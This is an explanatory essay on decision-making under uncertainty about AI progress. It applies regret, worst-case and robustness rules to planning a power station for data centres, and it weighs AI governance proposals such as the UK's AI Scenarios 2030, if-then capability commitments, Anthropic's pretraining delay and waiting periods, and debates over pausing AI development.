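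Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early use of the method, in which David Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments that tax carbon emissions should also subsidise cleaner technology. Their model simulated many different energy users, who chose technologies and influenced one another's later choices. A search algorithm selected 1,611 combinations of assumptions to represent the plausible futures. For each one, Robalino and Lempert measured a policy's regret, which is how much worse it performed than the best policy for that future.

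The combination of tax and subsidy could do better than a tax alone if users had different preferences and either the technology became cheaper as more people adopted it or users learned about it by adopting it. Robalino and Lempert also mapped which policy was better for each pair of probabilities, one that climate damage would be severe and one that the economy had these features. The combination was better when both probabilities were moderate or high. Governments could choose a policy by agreeing on which part of the map they were in, even if they disagreed on the exact probabilities.

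However, all 1,611 futures came from one model, so a mistake in its structure could have affected every result. There is also little evidence that the method improves long-run outcomes. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that it is too new for anyone to have observed the distant effects of decisions made with it.

### Plans that change along the way

The official can also plan a sequence of decisions. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set out a method for this in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). Planners commit to some short-term actions and decide in advance how later ones will depend on events. They first work out the conditions under which each measure would stop being good enough, then use scenarios to estimate when those conditions might arise.

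The Thames Estuary 2100 project had to plan London's flood defences for a century. According to *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, walls that were too low would leave historic areas open to flooding, walls that were too high would waste billions of pounds, and climate models could not reliably predict local conditions so far ahead. If a wall protects the city until the sea has risen by one metre, planners need to measure the sea level and begin the next stage early enough, but they don't need to agree on when the sea will rise that far.

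Planners need a trigger, which is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that sets off a prepared action. The right trigger depends on how long the action takes. Suppose extending the first unit of a power station takes three years. If demand doubles every three years, construction has to start when demand reaches half of the unit's capacity. If demand doubles every 18 months, it has to start at a quarter. The earlier trigger protects against acceleration but is more likely to cause a false alarm, since demand could reach a quarter of capacity and then level off.

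### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

A guarantee for the whole station is hard to reverse once the builders have poured the concrete, but refusing it can be just as hard to undo, because an official who changes course in 2030 can't recover the lost years of construction. Doorn (2025), in *Assessing risk management interventions from the perspective of intergenerational justice*, warns that a bias towards short-term safety can make such trade-offs unfair to later generations. Some of the taxpayers who would cover a failed loan in the 2040s are still children.

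Mogensen and Thorstad describe a simple measure of flexibility that Jonathan Rosenhead and colleagues proposed in 1972. It is the share of acceptable long-run plans that remain possible after the first decision. If ten plans would be acceptable, buying the site scores 80% if it keeps eight of them possible, and building the full station scores 30% if it keeps three.

Flexibility is valuable because the official may learn something before the next decision. The earlier example of updating on a year's growth in time horizons shows how much. If the official leaves out decline and "none of these", the starting probabilities become about 28% for acceleration, 44% for steady continuation and 28% for a plateau. Preparing then has the lowest expected loss, at 16.4, slightly below the 17.8 for acting strongly.

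Now suppose the official can see whether the best time horizon quadruples that year before choosing. If it does, acting strongly becomes the better choice, with an expected loss of 14.0 against 20.4 for preparing. If it doesn't, preparing remains the best choice, at 9.1. Weighted by the chance of each result, the expected loss is 12.3, about 4 points lower than without the evidence. Waiting is not worthwhile if the delay adds more than that to the expected loss. Knowing for certain which of the three futures was coming would lower the expected loss by about 8 points instead of 4.

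Evidence can't inform a decision if it arrives after the last moment to act. A power station that has to run by early 2033 and takes six years to build must be started by early 2027, so a measurement of time horizons at the end of 2027 would come too late. But if buying the site and obtaining permits in advance cuts the remaining work to four and a half years, construction can start as late as mid-2028, and the same measurement arrives in time. Preparation therefore makes later evidence more valuable and also reduces the loss if AI progress accelerates.

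Waiting for proof is especially risky if progress is accelerating, because by the time the trend is clear, demand may be growing faster than anyone can build to meet it.

### How the list of futures affects the result

The loss table leaves out decline. Suppose the loss from a collapse in AI investment would be 0 if the official had waited, 8 if the official had prepared, and 60 if the ministry had acted strongly and guaranteed a whole station that then had no customers. Acting strongly would then have a worst loss of 60, so an official following Wald's rule would switch to preparing, whether the chance of a collapse was 40% or one in a million. Comparing expected losses is more sensible, because a collapse with a 1% chance adds at most 0.6 points to any option's expected loss.

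Defenders of worst-case rules can reply that every rule depends in some way on the list of futures. Splitting one future into two changes equal weights, as happened with the plateau earlier, but it doesn't change what a worst-case rule chooses if both halves have the same losses. Ben-Haim accepts the objection in cases where nobody can draw a meaningful line between extreme and impossible events. A list of everything the laws of physics allow would make a worst-case rule too cautious to be useful.

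The official could sensibly leave out any future with less than, say, a 1% chance, but doing so requires roughly judging probabilities, which the rule was supposed to avoid.

### Whether robustness hides a probability

Claims that a plan works in most futures have a similar problem, because "most" depends on how the futures are counted. Across all possible ways to divide 100% probability among plateau, continuation and acceleration, preparing has the smallest expected loss in about 54%, acting strongly in 45% and waiting in under 2%. The decision theorist Martin Starr proposed choosing the option with the largest share, and the developers of robust decision making have cited his rule as an inspiration.

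Mogensen and Thorstad point out that Starr's rule treats every division of probability among the three futures as equally probable. Savage had argued that probabilities about probabilities reduce to ordinary ones. Here, averaging all the divisions gives each future a probability of one-third, which is the equal-weights prior the official was trying to avoid. Rosenhead's measure of flexibility has the same problem because it counts all acceptable plans equally.

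Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that one could reply that if the evidence supports only a range of probabilities, no single division is correct, and the size of a group of divisions doesn't measure how likely the group is to contain the truth. But they are not sure how persuasive this reply is, and they note that it doesn't work when planners count futures instead of probabilities, because exactly one of those futures will happen.

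A more practical reply is to report the thresholds instead of counting. A rule such as "Act strongly if acceleration is more than 36% likely" contains no hidden probability, and it lets the official's colleagues see which disagreement matters and what they would have to believe to support each option.

If probabilities are unavoidable, the official could make a best guess and minimise expected loss. The philosopher John Broome gives this advice for climate policy, telling decision-makers to "do your best with probabilities and values". But the best option on one guess may be disastrous on another that fits the evidence equally well. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* adds that expected utility can be the right standard for judging a decision without being the best procedure for making it. A committee may never agree on a full set of probabilities, but it can agree to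 test a plan and repair its weaknesses. Testing takes time and money, so it is more worthwhile when planning a power station than when making a routine purchase.

### Tolerable everywhere, good nowhere

A cautious rule can also lead to a plan that does poorly in every future. Suppose a foreign supplier offers a contract that would leave the ministry with a loss of 28 points whatever happens to AI. Wald's rule ranks the contract above acting strongly, because its worst loss is 28 rather than 30. Yet the contract is not the best choice under any set of probabilities, because a coin toss between preparing and acting strongly would have a lower expected loss in each future, at 17.5, 13.5 and 22.5. Savage's rule avoids the mistake in this case, since the worst regret is 28 for the contract and 25 for preparing.

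Satisficing can look vulnerable to the same objection, because it gives no credit for doing better than good enough. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, defend it when probabilities are too uncertain for anyone to maximise expected utility honestly. They recommend choosing the option that gives a good enough outcome under the widest range of circumstances. This makes most sense when there is a real threshold, such as having enough electricity to avoid blackouts.

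Mogensen and Thorstad offer another defence, which compares priors to voters. Starr's rule counts each prior as a vote only for the option that does best under that prior. If the official divided preparing into two nearly identical versions, the 54% for preparing could split into about 27% for each, and acting strongly would win with 45%. A satisficing rule counts each prior as a vote for every option that is acceptable under that prior, so similar options don't take votes from each other.

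The result then depends on the limit set for an acceptable expected loss. With a limit of 15, preparing is acceptable in 42% of the divisions and acting strongly in 25%. With a limit of 25, the figures are 86% and 92%. An official who sets the limit after seeing these figures can therefore choose which option is acceptable more often.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that a planner could first rule out plans that aren't robustly good enough, then choose among the rest on other grounds. Ben-Haim suggests breaking ties by asking which plan could benefit most if things go better than expected. In the official's case, expected loss seems a better way to choose among the remaining plans, because the probabilities may be good enough for comparing acceptable plans even if they are too uncertain to justify risking a disaster.

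## Plans meant to work on any trajectory

Like the energy official, governments, researchers and AI companies have to plan without agreed probabilities. They have published plans that they hope will work however AI develops. Each plan's benefits and drawbacks depend heavily on whether AI progress accelerates, continues steadily, levels off or declines.

### The UK Government's five scenarios

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, wrote *AI Scenarios 2030* so that government departments would plan against the same set of futures. For the first edition, drafted in 2023, the office consulted more than 70 experts and picked five factors that were both important and hard to predict. Giving each factor two extreme outcomes produced 32 combinations. The office removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

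For the June 2026 edition, the office kept the method and rewrote the scenarios. It also separated job losses from adoption, which made six factors, each scored from 1 to 5: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. The table shows three of the scores and what each scenario implies for computing power.

| Scenario | AI progress | Capability | Adoption | Job losses | Computing power |
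|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows after 2028 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Enough for the firms that want AI, after a market correction in 2028 |
| Open Frontier | Slows after 2028 | 1 | 3 | 3 | Conflict disrupts supply, and businesses turn to cheaper models that need less |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | 3 | 4 | 2 | Demand outgrows power grids and data centres |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | 3 | 5 | 4 | British supply falls short, and firms rely more on European data centres |
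| Take-Off | Accelerates | 5 | 4 | 5 | Shortages limit adoption only somewhat |

To stress-test a policy, a department asks, for each scenario, what would help or hinder the policy, who would gain or lose, and what the department should start, stop or change now. It gives priority to actions that make sense in several scenarios. The energy official would probably find that a new power station is badly needed in Augmented Growth but could have too few customers in Slow Burn.

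The office also recommends backcasting, in which a department chooses a future it wants and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. In another recommended exercise, the department considers shocks, such as a policy that fails or a trend that stops.

The main weakness of the set of scenarios is that even the lowest capability score describes systems substantially better than those of 2026. A policy could pass all five tests without being checked against a standstill in 2027 or a lasting loss of access to AI. Both slow scenarios include a fall in AI company valuations, but markets have mostly recovered or stabilised by 2030. A department can fill this gap with the shock exercise if it thinks to ask what would happen if investment collapsed permanently.

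The Department of Health and Social Care tested an even narrower range. It assumed AI would become highly capable and used only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios, because it thought the important question was how well the health system would use advanced AI. High capability may be the most likely future, but a plan to train fewer radiologists, for example, could work in all three scenarios and fail in Slow Burn, where public opposition discourages some uses of AI in healthcare.

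The office's idea of slow progress has changed since the first edition. It renamed "AI Disappoints" as Slow Burn because it now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. It lowered the capability score of the scenario now called Open Frontier from 3 to 1 to show that it represents a slowdown. It also added a new scenario, Augmented Growth, partly to balance the risks with more opportunities.

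The slow scenarios may already be out of date in mathematics, where the proofs of 2026 fit the two middle scenarios better. The slow scenarios describe AI that supports scientific advances but cannot drive breakthroughs by itself, while the middle ones have AI far outperforming experts in mathematics by 2030.

*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), gives more attention to a plateau. It sorts futures by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or several control advanced AI, and gives each of its five scenarios two endings. In "Plateau", good training data runs short, American investment stalls, and in 2027 a leading company bets on one enormous training run. In one ending, the run disappoints and AI shares crash, though people keep using the tools they have. In the other, the run succeeds, and a rival releases a similar model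 for anyone to download. A research collective breaks the model's safeguards, uncensored versions spread online, and hackers use them in a wave of cyberattacks.

CFG's dates have not held up, since the plateau it described was well under way by late 2026. Its two endings are still a useful test, because a plan made for a plateau should also work if the plateau ends.

### Measures that both camps support

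The authors of *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* disagree about the long run, but they jointly proposed policies in Asterisk that they considered sensible in any future:

- Developers of the most advanced AI should disclose their safety measures and explain in detail why they believe their systems are safe.
- Independent auditors should test systems during training and at the end of it.
- Governments should strengthen protection for whistleblowers and give outside safety researchers legal protection.
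- Governments should hire people with the technical expertise to track what AI can do and who is using it.
- Nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or government decisions.

| Story | What the measures gain | What they cost or miss |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Outsiders hear about rapid progress inside a company sooner | Audits may finish too late, and the measures do not slow anything down |
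| Steady continuation | Auditors and officials gain experience before more dangerous systems arrive | Companies have to do the paperwork and testing for every new model |
| Plateau | Officials can tell a real plateau from companies withholding models, and existing systems get closer scrutiny | Limits on autonomy could block useful applications for years |
| Decline | A buyer of a bankrupt company's models would have to explain how it will keep them safe | Struggling companies have less money for safety work |

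Most of the measures would hold up well under a plateau because their costs depend on how much AI development is happening. A company that trains fewer models pays for fewer audits, and whistleblower protection costs very little when nobody has anything to report. The limit on autonomy is the exception. If AI levelled off in 2029 but could already run a power grid more safely than people can, the limit could still keep it from doing so. *AI 2027* suggests that it might make sense to hand over such responsibilities once developers have rigorously shown that the systems are safe, so a law should say what evidence would be enough.

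If AI progress accelerates, the measures would be useful but probably too weak. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect controls on how people deploy AI to help manage its effects. *AI 2027* agrees about weaker systems, but predicts that those controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. The two camps mostly agree on how to gather information, but leave open what a government should do if an auditor finds something dangerous.

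### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment settles the response in advance. In the form Holden Karnofsky described in 2024, a developer promises to have specified protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. For example, the trigger could be the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The test could compare how well novices do on harmless substitute tasks with and without the model's help. The protections could be better filters and tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

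People who expect different futures can accept the same commitment. Someone who expects a plateau may think the trigger condition will never be met, in which case the main burden is the testing. Someone who expects acceleration gets a prepared response without first having to convince others about how fast AI will improve.

As with extending the power station, the trigger has to leave enough time for the response, and here for the gap between tests as well. If capability doubles at a steady pace, the highest safe trigger is:

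trigger level = danger level ÷ 2^((response time + time between tests) / doubling time)

Suppose a developer thinks models become dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, tests them every two months, and needs six months to improve its security. If time horizons double every four months, they can double twice in the combined eight months, so the developer should start improving its security once a model tests at 40 hours. If they double every two months, it should start at 10 hours.

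Suppose the developer chose 40 hours and progress then sped up to a doubling every two months. A model's time horizon could pass 40 hours just after one test, and the developer would measure it at 80 hours in the next. Two months later it would reach 160 hours, and the new security would still be four months from completion.

The measurement can also fail. METR's 228 tasks could not give reliable results above 16 hours, so nobody could have used them to check a 40-hour trigger. The Asterisk piece predicts that AI will soon saturate most existing benchmarks, so other triggers will have the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor, who co-wrote the piece, disagree with *AI 2027* about what saturation means. They think benchmarks measure real work poorly, so a high score might set off an expensive response to a model that is not dangerous. *AI 2027* treats some of the same benchmarks as important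 evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

One remedy is to require the developer to show that a model lacks the dangerous capability, and to start the planned response if the developer can't. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them. This approach causes more false alarms, including under a plateau. False alarms are acceptable if the response is a filter that the company can later relax, but much harder to justify if the response is to stop training.

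Another is to limit something easier to count. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) favours capping the computing power that companies use for AI research over blocking models that cross capability thresholds. A count of chips cannot saturate, but better algorithms get more out of each chip, so a fixed cap could become too loose if progress accelerated. If progress plateaued, the cap would hold back research that posed little danger.

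Governments are usually the slowest to respond. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. A legislature that wants to respond within months therefore has to pass the law before the trigger occurs.

In a decline, the main risk is that the response weakens. Existing models would be as dangerous as before, but a company short of money might lay off the people who were supposed to act.

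### Anthropic's pacing measures

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic was taking steps to slow its own progress. The main step, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), was to delay pretraining, the first major stage of training, for the company's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security of its weights. No incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would extend it if necessary.

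Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait, initially for 60 to 90 days. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company has also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance the frontier to projects such as alignment.

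Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time these measures would gain. The training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the company keeps doing research during the delay. The waiting periods gain more time, assuming that companies apply them to every new model.

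| Waiting period | Median delay before AI fully automates AI research | Median delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's latest model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay is longer than a single wait because the wait applies to each new AI model, but it is still fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse.

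A simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) supposes that six more generations of models separate us from losing control of AI, and that no progress happens during the waits. Waiting 14 days each time would then delay the loss of control by 84 days. Häggström considers even that hopelessly inadequate.

All these estimates assume that AI is greatly speeding up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. If progress is slower than that, the waiting period delays research much less. Suppose a new model makes research 20% faster than the previous one. Going without it for 14 days loses 2.8 days of work at the old pace. If the new model makes research only 2% faster, as it might in a plateau,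 the loss is about a quarter of a day. A waiting period therefore slows research most when AI is contributing most to it, which makes it a good policy for people who disagree about the future.

The drawbacks of the training delay follow a different pattern across the trajectories. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Under steady continuation or acceleration, Anthropic would give up part of its lead. Under a plateau, rivals would gain little in six weeks, and the extra security would become more valuable because stolen weights would stay close to the best available for years. Under decline, Anthropic would have the least money to spare for a voluntary delay, and no law would require one.

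The length of the training delay is also a poor measure of its value, since the delay was meant to make time for security and alignment work. Nobody has published an estimate of how much that work reduces the risk. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the company gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on such a public deception. Evaluators working inside the company with roughly the same access as employees would be a stronger check. Amodei wants the law to require them at every leading company, and Lifland agrees.

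### How much evidence should come before regulation

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should base AI policy on scientific evidence about the risks and invest in getting more of it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that demanding too much evidence can be harmful. Tobacco companies, for example, delayed regulation for decades by insisting that the science was unsettled. The paper concludes that the first aim of regulation should be to help people find and study the risks.

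These positions are closer than they sound, because both support making companies more transparent, which imposes little burden and produces evidence. The harder question is how much proof a government needs before it imposes a heavy one, such as a ban on training a certain kind of model.

Whether a government can reasonably wait for conclusive evidence before drafting a law on AI depends partly on how fast AI is improving. Suppose the law takes 18 months to come into force once drafting starts. Under a plateau, it will apply to much the same systems that prompted it, so waiting is reasonable. Under acceleration, waiting is dangerous because the law will apply to much more capable systems. If time horizons double every seven months, they will be about six times as long when the law comes into force, and if they double every four months, about 23 times as long.

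Acting early also has drawbacks if AI progress plateaus or declines. A rule against a danger that never arrives could remain in force for years, and large companies may be able to afford to comply while smaller ones can't.

A government can reduce both risks by passing a law whose burdensome powers take effect only when a specified condition is met, and which expires unless the legislature renews it. Passing such a law takes less evidence than using its powers, but somebody still has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to use them. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous releases and training, through a clearly defined process that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland expects judgements to be disputed anyway because the science of risk assessment is immature, but would still rather give the government this power than trust companies to judge their own products.

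### Choices that stay risky

Some decisions are too large or too hard to reverse for any plan to make them safe. An official planning a power station for data centres can build it in stages, connect it to the general grid so that other customers can use it, and sign contracts that require data-centre companies to pay for the capacity they reserve. These steps reduce the loss if demand falls short, or move it to someone else. However, the contracts would be least reliable in a collapse, when the companies that signed them might go bankrupt. Data centres are even riskier, because a building designed for AI chips has fewer other uses than a power station.

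Planners of large retraining schemes have to guess which jobs will exist. In the UK's Augmented Growth scenario, many new roles involve integrating and overseeing AI. In its Transformation Economy scenario, people override AI less and less, only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, and the new roles depend on manual skill, physical presence or human contact. A three-year course in supervising AI would suit Augmented Growth, but in Transformation Economy it would train people for jobs that were disappearing. In the Slow Burn scenario, most sectors lose few jobs, so a large retraining scheme would be mostly unnecessary.

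These two middle scenarios have the same capability score, so a government that knew how fast AI would improve still wouldn't know what to teach. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues likewise disagreed far more about AI's economic effects than about its pace. Shorter courses and income support for anyone who loses a job would be easier to adapt, although a government might not be able to expand a small scheme fast enough if job losses came as suddenly as they do in Transformation Economy.

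A long pause in AI development is the most disputed choice. Amodei calls it infeasible and undesirable. He believes that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that companies can build it safely. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume as slowly as competition allowed if the talks failed.

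They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe and whether China would cooperate. Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. A six-week delay fits within that lead, but a pause of several years would require an international agreement or a willingness to fall behind. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks a company on course for disaster should stop regardless of what its rivals do.

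If AI progress is about to accelerate, a pause joined by all the leading countries could provide extra time when it is most valuable, but a pause by one country could let another take the lead. If progress continues steadily, a pause would delay several years of benefits. If progress plateaus, a pause would sacrifice less progress but also prevent less danger. A pause could itself cause investment to decline, because lenders who had financed data centres for future models would lose much of their expected return.

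In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. This is less drastic than a pause and would cost little by comparison. Governments could leave the tools unused if progress levelled off, but if they waited for progress to accelerate before developing them, it would be too late.

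Even with good tools, governments would have to decide when to end a pause. They could keep studying existing models and testing safety methods on them, but they could no longer see how quickly new models improve. After three years, they might still not know whether progress had been about to accelerate or level off.
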